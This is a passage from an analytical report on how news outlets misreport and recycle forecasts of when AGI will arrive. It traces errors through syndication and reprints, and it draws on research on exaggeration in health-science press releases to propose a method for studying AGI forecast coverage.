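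The short answer at the top of the page, "Between late 2020s and early 2030s", gives very little weight to the survey respondents. They make up about 60% of the 10,000, and most of their surveys put the 50% date between 2047 and 2061. The short answer is closer to the entrepreneurs' predictions. The Metaculus forecast for general AI is also much earlier than most of the survey dates. There are decent arguments for trusting forecasters and insiders over a survey from 2023, but the size of the collection doesn't support the short answer, because most of the people in it answered differently. Between the two versions of the page, the start of the survey range moved seven years later while the short answer moved earlier.

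### From 2047 to "2040 at the latest"

News outlets treated the collection itself as a finding. Popular Mechanics based the story about a singularity within six months, which intuitivefred888 reprinted, on it. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* used a February 2025 version and described about 8,600 predictions from "scientists, AI experts and entrepreneurs", but did not mention the Metaculus users. The article also said that the 2023 survey of 2,778 scientists "suggested AGI will be achieved by 2040 at the latest".

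Grace and her colleagues had reported a 50% chance by 2047. Their combined curve passes 20% in 2031, so the chance it gives for 2040 is probably a little under 40%, which the phrase "at the latest" presents as a certainty.

The error began before Live Science. In the May 2025 version of the list, Dilmegani wrote that the survey's milestone "is estimated to occur until 2040", with no probability. The page often uses "until" to mean "by", and Live Science seems to have read the word as a deadline. Dilmegani doesn't explain the choice of 2040. It could be a mistake, or it could come from the half of respondents who gave a number of years, since their combined forecast reaches 50% in about 2040. By November 2026 the entry correctly gave "a 50% chance" by 2047.

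A journalist who opened the original paper would have found the right figure in its abstract. The error also affected the article's opening lines, which said that scientists generally expected AGI before 2040, "slashing 20 years off previous predictions". With the correct date, the change from the 2022 survey was 13 years.

Live Science also misread the range of survey results. For most surveys in the list, the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving fell between 2040 and 2061. The article instead reported a 50% probability that human-level AI would arrive "at some point between 2040 and 2061", which leaves the other 50% to be split among earlier dates, later dates and never. Dilmegani's sentence was ambiguous enough to be read this way.

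The 2026 date in the headline came from Amodei, one of the 12 named people. The article also said AGI was "a matter of when, not if". Dilmegani had written that most experts considered it inevitable, but in one of the listed surveys, 21% of the 32 experts thought it would never happen. Live Science included the computer scientist Yann LeCun's objection that current methods can't reach human-level intelligence, and put "not all scientists agree" in its headline. The article therefore gave readers a fair idea that the subject was disputed, but it misreported the largest survey.

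### A survey about methods reported as a forecast

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Journalists most often quote its finding that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey did not ask when AGI would arrive, as Dilmegani notes, but the May 2025 version of the list placed it among the surveys in which researchers "estimated when AGI/singularity might occur". The November 2026 version moved it to a section of other comments.

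*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) used the AAAI's 76% result to support that date. The article, published on a small news site in October 2026, repeated the mistaken claim from January that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. Its key points listed the AAAI result next, and its search-engine description said experts agreed that language models lacked key reasoning, "setting back progress". A reader would conclude that three-quarters of researchers shared the later timeline.

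Their answers don't show when they expect AGI. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new idea may expect that idea next year or next century, and someone who thinks scaling is enough may still expect AGI to take decades. Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott, whose forecast is also in Dilmegani's list, believe that AI still needs at least one breakthrough in long-term memory. That view would place them among the 76%, yet they give AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and 80% by 2030.

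## Syndication, republication and old predictions returning as news

The 2034 date in Voss's October 2026 headline was nine months old. It came from January newspaper reports that the AI 2027 team had publicly corrected, and the team had since moved its forecasts earlier. Outlets routinely copy one another's articles, usually with permission. A copy repeats the first report's errors and omissions, and because it has its own publication date, readers may mistake an old forecast for a new one.

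### How one article reaches many outlets

News agencies such as Agence France-Presse (AFP) and Reuters write stories for other outlets, which pay to run them. Newspapers and magazines also license their own articles to partners. Portals such as Yahoo and MSN rely heavily on other publishers' work, as ifeng did when it carried 程's article on Hassabis. Some sites rewrite a competitor's story without an agreement, and a few use software to do it. Search engines and chatbots may then summarise whichever version they find.

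In February 2026 a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, passed through four companies within days. He made it in an interview with the Financial Times, and Angelo (2026) reported it for Fortune on 13 February in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*. Three days later Allwork.Space, a site about working life, republished the Fortune article as *Microsoft AI Chief Predicts All White-Collar Work Will Be Done By AI* (2026). A note under the article says the site gets such pieces from "leading publications such as Fortune" through a collaboration with Reuters.

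These reports all relied on the same interview, and the outlets that repeated it never needed to ask Suleyman anything. A reader who sees the forecast in several places might still assume that several newsrooms have checked it. The 2034 date is a worse case. It appeared in The Independent in January, on other sites over the following months, and in Voss's article in October, and every copy traced back to the default settings of one website.

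### How much news is copied

In *News journalism and public relations*, Moloney, Jackson and McQueen describe what critics call "churnalism", in which journalists have become "passive processors" who churn out press releases and agency stories and no longer gather news.

The best-known measurement comes from Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) at Cardiff University. *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* examined two weeks of British domestic news from March and April 2006, with 2,207 items from The Guardian, The Times, The Independent, The Daily Telegraph and the Daily Mail, and 402 from radio and television. The researchers chose mostly prestigious outlets, where they expected the least copying. For each item, they looked for agency stories, press releases and earlier coverage with the same facts and quotations.

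| Where the content came from | Newspapers | Broadcasters |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly or mainly from agencies or other media | 49% | 27% |
| Wholly or mainly from publicity material | 19% | 17% |
| Wholly or mainly from these sources combined | 60% | 34% |

The first two rows add up to more than the third because some stories count in both. For example, a newspaper may print an agency story based on a company's press release. Lewis and colleagues found 259 stories that seemed to consist entirely of publicity material, and 47% of those closely matched agency copy. Reporters at the Press Association, the main British agency, complained that they had to write up to ten stories a day, which made them rely on ready-made material too.

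Readers had little chance of noticing the copying. The text of 30% of the newspaper stories repeated agency or other media copy almost word for word, but only 1% credited an agency, and 72% carried a named journalist's byline. Most stories rested on a single main source, and newspapers visibly tried to check it or put it in context in only half of those.

The figures for publicity are probably too low, because a publicist who phones a reporter leaves no press release to find. The figures for agency copy could be too high, because a reporter and an agency journalist who attended the same press conference would both quote it. The researchers thought such coincidences were unlikely to explain much, as most journalists look at the agency's version before writing their own.

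Lewis, Williams and colleagues blamed workload in *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, a longer report on the same research. Staff numbers on national newspapers had stayed fairly level while each journalist was producing about three times as much copy as twenty years earlier. The researchers also traced individual stories and found that some journalists used both a press release and an agency's rewrite of it. The agency version could make the release seem more newsworthy, although it added no independent evidence.

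More recent studies have compared texts by computer, which allows much larger samples. *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round* (Boumans, Trilling and colleagues, 2018) compared a year of Dutch agency copy (119,452 items) with 247,161 articles from the country's main print and online outlets. The agency was responsible for "up to 75%" of online news articles. That figure is a maximum, but the study also found that much online news was agency copy published with little or no editing.

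Print seems to have changed less. *A Gatekeeper among Gatekeepers* covers political news in Dutch newspapers in 1996, 2008 and 2013. The national news agency's influence on the printed papers grew only slightly over that period. In 2013 the online papers relied on the agency so heavily that they closely resembled one another.

*Pulling a rabbit out of a hat* (2025) traces 47% of online articles in Latvia about a local government reform to the country's one national news agency. The study measured copying in two ways, by the words that two texts share and by the number of characters that must change to turn one text into the other.

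None of this research looked at AI news, where the share could be higher or lower. Few newsrooms employ someone who could confidently rewrite an AI story, which favours copying, but specialist sites do a good deal of their own interviewing. The studies measured where text came from, not whether it was right. An agency reporter who spends a day on a story may well write a better one than a local editor would in an hour.

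### An AFP report that kept its balance

Fortune's March 2025 article about researchers who saw executives' AGI predictions as marketing was an AFP report, and the Canadian site Digital Journal carried a virtually identical text. Fortune published it as *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), and Digital Journal published it as *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (Barfield). Both headlines mention a disagreement.

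Barfield opened with the companies, quoting Altman's remark that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view" and Amodei's phrase "could come as early as 2026". He gave most of the article to people outside the companies, including LeCun, who rejected the idea that scaling up language models would be enough to reach human-level intelligence, and Kristian Kersting, a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Kersting argued that businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off", and that their warnings about dangerous AI helped to make everyone else dependent on them.

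Barfield noted that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both prominent scientists, also warn about powerful AI. Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies developing them, which could explain the dispute even if all the optimists were sincere. He also thought that AGI deserved planning even if it came much later than Altman and Amodei expected, just as governments would plan for a chance of aliens arriving by 2030.

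Readers of either version got all of this. Copying the full text unedited preserved the report's balance, whereas a site that rewrote it in 200 words might have kept only Altman and one sceptic.

Reprinting the article also preserved its weaknesses. Barfield quoted the first half of Amodei's sentence but left out the second, which said that powerful AI could take much longer, so both outlets published the date without that caveat. Both also ran the claim that most academics in the field appeared to back LeCun, which rests on the AAAI survey about methods. Digital Journal's photo caption is less precise than the article. It changes "over three-quarters" to 75% and applies the result to scaling up language models, although the survey asked about "current approaches". Even when an article is reprinted word for word, someone else may write the headline, captions and summary.

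### The Guardian's article after the correction

The Irish Examiner ran The Guardian's January 2026 article about Kokotajlo under the same headline, minus the word "Leading". The Examiner's website shows non-subscribers only the headline, a photograph and two sentences, the first of which contains the misleading phrase "than he initially predicted". The Guardian's qualifications came further down, so non-subscribers don't see them, though subscribers would if the Examiner ran the whole article.

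TechCentral.ie published *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) on 7 January. The site credits Business AM, another publisher, but the opening closely follows The Guardian's. The Guardian described a superintelligence "outfoxing world leaders" before destroying humanity, and TechCentral.ie describes one that would "overtake world leaders". The Guardian's "in April" became "earlier this year", which was wrong by January because the scenario had come out the previous April. The story most likely went from The Guardian to Business AM to TechCentral.ie, with a rewrite at one or both steps.

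TechCentral.ie told readers that the team had presented 2027 as a probabilistic estimate and not a definitive forecast, an important qualification that Inc's headline omitted. But TechCentral.ie's subheading moves the "doomer scenario" to 2030, while its text gives the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. The text also puts the possible extinction of humanity in the mid-2030s, although AI kills everyone in 2030 in the scenario's bad ending.

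The team's correction of 27 January named only five outlets, and neither Irish site was among them. For the correction to reach TechCentral.ie's readers through the press, The Guardian would have had to publish it, then Business AM, then TechCentral.ie. News agencies can send corrections to the outlets that pay for their stories, although someone at each outlet still has to act on them. A site that has rewritten another site's rewrite has no such link to the original, and its editors may not know a correction exists.

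In June 2026 the free part of the Irish Examiner's page still had no note about the correction. By then the correction was out of date, because the team's April forecasts had moved earlier. The AI Futures Project added a line at the top of its post directing readers to the newer figures. A reader who found the Examiner's page in June would have learned that the forecast had moved later, but not that it had since moved earlier.

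### Countdowns in Popular Mechanics

When an article is republished, a prediction such as "within six months" becomes misleading because the six months appear to start from the new publication date. Popular Mechanics, an American science and technology magazine, has been the source of several such headlines about the singularity. The table gives the date of each magazine story, except for the two 2025 entries, which use the dates of blog reprints.

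| Headline | Date | Latest date implied | Where the forecast came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| "within just 7 years" | January 2023 | January 2030 | Translated's figures on editing time |
| "Within 20 Years" | July 2025 | July 2045 | Ray Kurzweil |
| "Within the Next 6 Months" | September 2025 | March 2026 | Dario Amodei |

Three sources had given dates for three different things. A translation company's date was based on a measure of its own business. Amodei's was for "powerful AI", which he had explicitly separated from the singularity. Only Kurzweil was forecasting the singularity in the usual sense. A regular reader could have mistaken these differences for experts repeatedly changing their minds by decades.

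Orf (2025), in *A Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 20 Years*, was open about the age of the idea, writing that Kurzweil had "long argued" for a date around the middle of the century and was repeating it in a newer book. Kurzweil's date of 2045 had not changed, so the same headline could have appeared in any earlier year with a number larger than 20.

The six-month headline has more serious problems. It ended with "Scientists Suggest", but the near date came from Amodei alone. He trained as a physicist, so "scientist" might be acceptable, but the plural is wrong, and the story's source, Dilmegani's AIMultiple list, included him as the head of a company. At that time, the list put the researchers' forecasts at around 2040 and the entrepreneurs' at around 2030.

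There is also no sign that Amodei had said "six months" about the singularity. In October 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026". The start of 2026 was about six months away in the middle of 2025, so the headline writer probably counted forward to that date. If so, the six months ended at the very start of the earliest year Amodei thought possible. By September that date was less than four months away, but readers of the blog's copy would have counted six months forward to the following March. The other possibility is that the headline writer confused this with Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months.

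El Cronista's *La inteligencia artificial podría superar a los humanos antes de lo previsto*, a Spanish-language report on the same analysis, then attributed the countdown to Amodei himself, referring to the six months "proposed" by Anthropic's chief executive. But it also said that scientists expected AGI around 2040 and that estimates ranged over several decades. Readers could at least see that the six-month figure was one man's, which the words "Scientists Suggest" had hidden.

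### Suleyman's forecast in February and May

Suleyman's words in the Financial Times interview were fairly precise. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as expecting human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". He then described white-collar work done at a computer, such as law, accounting, project management and marketing, and predicted that AI would fully automate "most of those tasks" within 12 to 18 months. Counted from February 2026, that period ends between February and August 2027.

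Suleyman's forecast is about tasks and does not directly predict how many people will lose their jobs. The Decoder pointed out that his boss, Satya Nadella, expects new and more demanding tasks to appear as AI takes over existing ones. The Decoder used the word "Most" in its headline, in quotation marks, while Fortune used "all white-collar work". Angelo added that law and business graduates would be "out of luck" in 18 months, though he correctly wrote "most tasks" further down.

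On 16 May Fortune republished *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) under the same headline with a new date.

| Version | Published | Claim in the headline | Deadline for someone reading it that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelo, first version | 13 February 2026 | All white-collar work in 18 months | August 2027 |
| Allwork.Space | 16 February 2026 | All white-collar work "By Next Year" | Some time in 2027, or its start |
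| Angelo, second version | 16 May 2026 | All white-collar work in 18 months | November 2027 |
| Irish Examiner | After Fortune's second version | White-collar work "by 18 months" | November 2027 or later |

So the deadline moved three months later, although Suleyman had said nothing new. Fortune did disclose the article's age. The opening now placed the interview "earlier this year", a sentence near the end mentioned the three months since, and a note at the foot gave the February date. Fortune had also updated the figure for AI-related job cuts. But the May text still called an essay from February "the viral essay of the week", and anyone who saw only the headline and the date would have thought the forecast was new.

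It is reasonable to revisit a prediction after three months, and the second version began to do so. Angelo now wrote that the forecast had not aged well, because evidence was mounting that AI was "kind of a bust". That verdict came far too early, since the forecast still had about 15 months to run. It also fit poorly with the headline, which repeated the forecast in a stronger form than Suleyman had used.

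The Irish Examiner then republished the May text under the headline *Microsoft AI chief says white-collar work will be automated by 18 months*. The newspaper improved the headline by dropping "all", and it credited Fortune at the end. It left out the note about February, so readers had to work out the date from the phrases "earlier this year" and "three months". It also cut much of the contrary evidence, including the study in which AI slowed programmers down and an economist's finding that profit margins had barely changed outside big technology companies. It kept the statement that AI had made only "a small splash" in professional services.

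In a comment published by the University of Technology Sydney on 22 May (UTS, 2026), Michael Davis, a research fellow in law, observed that Suleyman's prediction was "getting another run" in the business and technology press. Unlike the headline writers, he subtracted the time that had passed since the prediction was made, which left nine to 15 months. He compared the revival to tabloid stories about giant sharks. Yet although he was criticising hype, Davis repeated a stronger version of the claim, in which people had 12 to 18 months before AI had "completely absorbed" their jobs. Suleyman had been talking about most of the tasks.

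Suleyman gave his timeline in months, but the first outlet could have added the calendar date. "By August 2027" would have meant the same thing in every republished copy.

### A quotation from 2024

Old remarks by sceptics also return as news. On 3 October 2026 the technology site TechRadar published *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). The headline quotes Chollet, an AI researcher who created a well-known series of reasoning tests, as saying that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He thought the company had drawn the whole field into language models at the expense of other ideas.

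Chollet made the remark in 2024, but the "Quote of the day" headline doesn't give the year. Unlike a line from Einstein, a quote from a living researcher could be recent, so readers can't tell that this one is two years old. The field changes every few months, and readers can't tell from the headline whether Chollet would still make the same judgement about language models.

The remark is also easy to misread as a timeline. Chollet was comparing the progress the field made with the progress he thinks it could have made, and he gave no date for AGI. A hurried reader who notices only "AGI" and "five to 10 years" might think he predicted AGI between 2031 and 2036.

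Voss used the same remark nine days later and handled it better. The article's key points and text both describe it as a 2024 comment that had recirculated in October.

### Kokotajlo's median in October 2026

Voss was less careful with Kokotajlo, whose supposed move to 2034 supplied the headline. In April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI closer, to about the middle of 2029, and in August the summary of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described the team's timelines as slightly shorter again. The headline date in Voss's 12 October article was therefore about five years too late, and "pushes AGI back" described the opposite of Kokotajlo's two latest revisions.

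In the article, Voss discusses test results from September 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a reader would reasonably assume that the forecast was equally recent. The article also predicts superintelligence in about 2034, the same year it gives for AGI.

The correction had been online for more than eight months by then, free to read and in the forecasters' own words, but the headline still used the wrong figure. The correction listed Kokotajlo's medians year by year, and its title made clear that it was about how the forecasts had changed. A search for his name and "timelines" might have found it or one of the many articles that repeated the error. These few cases can't show how often corrections fail to reach later writers.

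Voss also quoted Kokotajlo's phrase "somewhat slower" as part of his January change of mind, but it came from the November 2025 post that The Independent had already connected with the team's December model. In the next sentence of that post, Kokotajlo gave his estimate as "around 2030".

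## Where exaggeration enters: findings from research on science news

Newsrooms and rewriting sites introduced many of the errors described so far, but Anthropic and Translated also strengthened forecasts in their own announcements. These few cases can't show which is more common. Research on health news gives a better idea, because researchers can compare a scientific paper with its press release and the resulting news stories.

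### Papers, press releases and news stories

For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for advice to change behaviour, claims about people that came from studies of animals or cells, and causal claims that came from correlations. An example of the last would be saying that wine causes cancer because wine drinkers have more cancer.

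Coders graded the strength of each claim. For causal claims, they used a seven-level scale that ran from no statement, through "associated with" and "might increase", to "increases". A release or story counted as exaggerated if its main claim was stronger than anything in the paper's abstract or discussion. A second coder repeated about a quarter of the coding and agreed with the first 91% of the time.

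Between 33% and 40% of the releases exaggerated, depending on the kind of claim. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories about it did too, compared with 18% when the release was faithful to the paper. Exaggerated news was therefore 4.5 times as likely after an exaggerated release. The study reports this as an odds ratio, which is a much larger number. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the ratio is:

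(0.81 ÷ 0.19) ÷ (0.18 ÷ 0.82) ≈ 19

The published figure is 19.7, which differs from the result calculated here because these percentages are rounded. A reporter who wrote that exaggerated news was "20 times as likely" would overstate the study's finding.

These rates, combined with the number of stories in each group, suggest that 70% to 86% of the exaggerated stories followed a release with the same kind of exaggeration. Journalists also introduced exaggeration in 10% to 18% of stories based on releases that had none.

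Two later studies used the same method. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 press releases from eight journals, including The Lancet and Nature. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) examined releases from the original 20 universities from 2014 and 2015.

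| Source and year of releases | Kind of claim | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated after a faithful release | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Universities, 2011 | Cause | 33% | 81% | 18% | 19.7 |
| Universities, 2011 | Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56.1 |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% | 2.4 |
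| Journals, 2011 | Cause | 21% | 80% | 26% | 10.9 |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Cause | 27% | 82% | 16% | 23.7 |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Animals to people | 21% | 72% | 9% | 26.5 |

The result for causal claims held up well, but the result for advice disappeared. Bratton and colleagues think this happened because of how they defined exaggerated advice. A journalist who reports a possible benefit of chocolate may sensibly add that readers shouldn't eat too much of it, and the coders would have recorded that as exaggeration.

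Exaggerated claims about people based on animal research fell from 36% to 21% in the press releases. Most of the universities had by then promised to mention animal research openly in their publicity, which probably helped.

The same group at Cardiff University led all three studies. Bratton and colleagues report that an independent Dutch team, Schat and colleagues, also found a strong link between exaggeration in press releases and in the news.

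These studies can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A press officer and a journalist could each overstate a tempting result, even if the journalist never read the release. A scientist could also make the stronger claim to both of them. But Lewis and colleagues found in a study of British newspapers that journalists rely heavily on press releases, so some influence is likely. Sumner and colleagues did not put all the blame on press officers, because scientists usually help draft the releases and approve them. In a small survey, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own releases had been exaggerated.

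### A trial that edited the releases

In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) used a randomised trial to test whether the wording of press releases affects news stories. Nine British press offices sent them health releases before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 of these to four groups. For the first group, they suggested a headline and main claim that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both changes, and the control group got only a synonym for an unimportant word. The press offices could reject any suggestion. Coders who did not know which group a release belonged to then examined 2,257 news stories.

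| Outcome | Groups with the change and without it, as randomised | Releases with cautious or matching wording and without it, whatever their group |
|---|---|---|
| News headline matched the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| Main claim in the news matched the evidence | 62% and 60% (not significant) | 67% and 39% |
| News included a statement about cause and effect | 15% and 10% (not significant) | 20% and under 1% |

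The differences in the last column are much larger, but they have the same weakness as the 2014 results. They compare releases by their final wording, which the press offices chose, so something else about those releases could explain the differences. Only the middle column keeps the benefit of randomisation, and its one significant difference is four percentage points.

The trial changed the main claim in relatively few releases, so its weak results don't show that journalists ignore what releases say. Most press officers already wrote cautiously. Among releases about observational studies, 82% of main claims matched the evidence without any intervention and 91% with it. The two groups due to get better-matched claims contained 144 releases, but most already matched the evidence or made no causal claim, so the team suggested a new main claim for only 59. Press offices adopted 35 of the suggestions.

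The positive result is also hard to interpret, and some of it may have been luck. Press offices changed only nine headlines at the team's suggestion, and nearly all of the improvement in news headlines came from the group that received both changes.

In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported that exaggerated causal claims in press releases fell after the 2014 study came out. The earlier research may have made press officers more careful, but the timing alone can't show that it did.

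*Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) reports that American news coverage made scientific findings sound slightly less certain, on average, than the papers' abstracts did. The researchers trained a language model on people's ratings of how certain a sentence sounded, then used it to compare 6,586 findings that appeared in both places. Journalists often blurred exact figures with words such as "roughly", but they were also more likely to leave out the scientists' own expressions of doubt. The speaker's doubt is often the most important part of a forecast, and the rewritten reports of Goertzel's talk left out his admission that he could be wrong.

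### Whether uncertainty costs trust

Forecasters may prefer to give a single year because they fear a range will sound like ignorance. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear with figures such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. In the first experiment, 1,122 people each read a short text that gave either the figure alone, the figure with a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or the figure with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

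The vague sentence made people trust the number much less, while the range had no significant effect. In the four experiments combined, the range did reduce trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the sentence. The range hardly affected trust in the people who produced the number.

Adding "estimated" or "around" did no harm either, but readers did not seem to notice that these words expressed uncertainty. They may be more likely to notice it with "could". Adams and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers distinguished cautious phrases such as "may cause" from strong ones such as "causes".

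The most realistic test took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Visitors to an article about unemployment saw one of three versions at random, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who read that the rate had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure less certain than those who saw only 3.9%. They did not trust the number, the statisticians or the journalist any less. However, people who answer a survey may be unusually patient readers.

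All these figures described the present or recent past. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) included a prediction in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In May 2020 they gave 2,309 people in Britain an estimate of daily Covid-19 deaths for either the past week or the coming week. The forecast was about 591 deaths a day, and some participants also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. Again, the range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source, while a vague sentence lowered trust in the number.

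But people who saw the range did not think the forecast was more uncertain than people who saw only 591 did. The range may have done no harm because it made so little impression. Readers seem to expect some uncertainty in a forecast anyway, since those who saw a single figure thought the number of deaths next week was less certain than the number last week.

Other experiments found that giving a range can reduce trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier one in which a range for future Covid-19 deaths reduced people's general trust in scientists. In their own larger experiment, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range around a current hospitalisation rate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. Averages can also hide disagreement among readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* summarises older studies in which ranges suggested honesty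 and competence to 25–49% of participants, but dishonesty and incompetence to 8–20%.

The effect of reporting uncertainty seems to depend a good deal on the kind of uncertainty. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments from 48 publications. None of the experiments that used ranges or probabilities found that these reduced belief or credibility. Most of the harm came from messages that showed scientists disagreeing, and those messages never had a positive effect.

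The first finding is reassuring for forecasters, but reporters covering AGI have to deal with the second. Experts' dates differ by decades, and an article that left this out would mislead readers. An accurate article may therefore lose some of their trust.

### Whether caution costs coverage

Press officers have a reason to exaggerate if it gets their work into the papers. In the 2014 study, exaggerated releases were seven percentage points more likely to receive coverage for each of the three kinds of claim. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the data could not rule out an advantage of 20 points. In the study of journals, releases with exaggerated advice received less coverage (34% against 53%). The Dutch team found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to be covered as faithful ones. The evidence that exaggeration increases coverage is therefore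 inconsistent, but it doesn't rule out an effect.

Press releases can probably include caveats without losing news coverage. Sumner and colleagues combined the university and journal releases from 2011 and found caveats in only about 15% of those where one would have been relevant. The odds of a caveat in the news were more than nine times as high when the release had one, and there was no sign that caveats reduced coverage. In the randomised trial, 53% of releases in the groups that were offered a statement about cause and effect received coverage, compared with 56% in the other groups, but the difference was not significant.

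Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, also tested the effect of caveats on readers and journalism students. Readers thought the scientists were more cautious when a story ended with a caveat, and found the story just as interesting. In a mock newsroom, the students were as willing to publish releases with caveats as those without. However, the students had no traffic targets to meet, and the Dutch team had found a small negative link between caveats and real coverage.

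### What carries over to AGI forecasts

The researchers who studied health news could always compare the coverage with a paper. Some AGI forecasts can be checked in a similar way, against Amodei's essays, published survey results or a podcast recording. Hassabis's October forecast reached the public through a newspaper profile, so outsiders can compare later reports with the profile but can't check the profile against the interview.

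In health research, the scientist, the peer reviewers and the press officer are usually different people. The head of an AI company can make a forecast, promote it and benefit from it without any outside review. The closest parallel to a press release that overstates a paper is Anthropic's web page, which used "we expect" where Amodei's essay had used "could". If an executive's original forecast is overstated, a news story that copies it exactly will show no exaggeration on Sumner's scale. The studies of health news have the same limitation, because a paper can exaggerate its own results, but peer reviewers remove at least some of that exaggeration.

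Exaggeration is harder to identify in reports of forecasts. A coder who knows that a health study is observational also knows that a news story can fairly say "may increase" but not "increases". There is no such rule for deciding whether the evidence for AGI by 2030 supports "could", "probably will" or neither. The coder can only check the report against the forecaster's own probability, and many forecasters don't give one.

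The results on caveats and coverage may not apply to AGI forecasts either. Editors still have a story if vitamin D only "may" prevent bowel cancer, but with AGI the early date is often the whole story. If a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance by 2028, an accurate headline could be "AGI unlikely by 2028", which few editors would want to publish.

The experiments on trust used ranges that were narrow compared with forecasts of human-level AI. A forecast of 371 to 1,081 deaths in a week is wide for an official statistic, but Adamczewski's range for human-level AI runs from 2048 to 2103. Readers might decide that someone who can't narrow it down further knows nothing useful.

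The conclusion that exaggeration mostly starts at the source is therefore only a hypothesis for AGI. Translated's singularity claim fits it well, but the AI 2027 correction does not, because the newspapers themselves introduced the error when they attributed a date from the forecasters' website to the wrong person.

### A way to study AGI forecasts

None of these press-release studies coded AGI forecasts. The earlier counts of AI news covered its sources and tone but did not trace forecasts back to the original words. The AI Futures Project compared news reports with its own forecast, but it listed only five outlets, all of which it thought had made mistakes, so its list can't show how common such mistakes are.

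A better study would start with the forecasts rather than the headlines. Researchers could choose a fixed group of executives, academics, forecasters and surveys, and collect every dated prediction from them over two or three years, including those that got no coverage. For each prediction, they would gather the original wording, any announcement or summary by the speaker's organisation, and the news stories from the following month.

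Coders would then record the same details from every text. In this invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 if governments do nothing to slow it down.

| Text | Milestone | Year | Strength | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's essay | AGI | 2030 | 20% chance | No government slowdown |
| Company announcement | AGI | 2030 | "could" | Missing |
| News headline | Superintelligence | 2030 | "expected" | Missing |

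The year is the same in all three texts, so a study that compared only dates would find nothing wrong. The company dropped the number and the condition, and the headline writer changed the milestone and strengthened the claim. Coders should also record changes that move a forecast later or weaken it, because these are errors too.

The health studies suggest several precautions. Headlines need separate codes because reporters often don't write them. Reprints of one article are not independent decisions, and the statistics have to allow for that. Software that counts words such as "may" would miss a good deal of the uncertainty in a text. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* found only a moderate correlation (0.55) between the number of hedges in a sentence and how certain people thought it sounded. For example, a sentence saying that more research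 is needed can express strong doubt without a hedge.

The sample should include specialist outlets as well as newspapers. Fiscutean and Rosu found that science publications used more uncertain language than general media in their pandemic coverage, and continued to do so after general media had returned to their earlier level of uncertain language.

Coding 300 forecasts at three to four hours per set would take 900 to 1,200 hours, not counting any double-checking. A small team could manage that, but the project would still show only an association, as the 2014 study did.

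A trial that edited announcements would be harder. The LEAP panel surveys its experts monthly, so a researcher would have only about 12 announcements a year to randomise, and Adams's team struggled even with 312. Experiments on readers are more practical. Researchers could randomly show people a single year for AGI, a range of several decades or a vague warning about uncertainty, then ask when they expect AGI and how much they trust the forecaster. They could also ask working editors which of these versions they would publish.

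### Advice to researchers and reporters

Some advice for forecasters has experimental support, although the experiments used health news and official statistics. Forecasters should give numbers rather than say only that the future is uncertain. "20% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2040" fits in the title of an announcement. Caveats should be in the announcement itself, because reporters rarely add ones that aren't there. The evidence for including caveats is mostly correlational, but adding one takes only a sentence.

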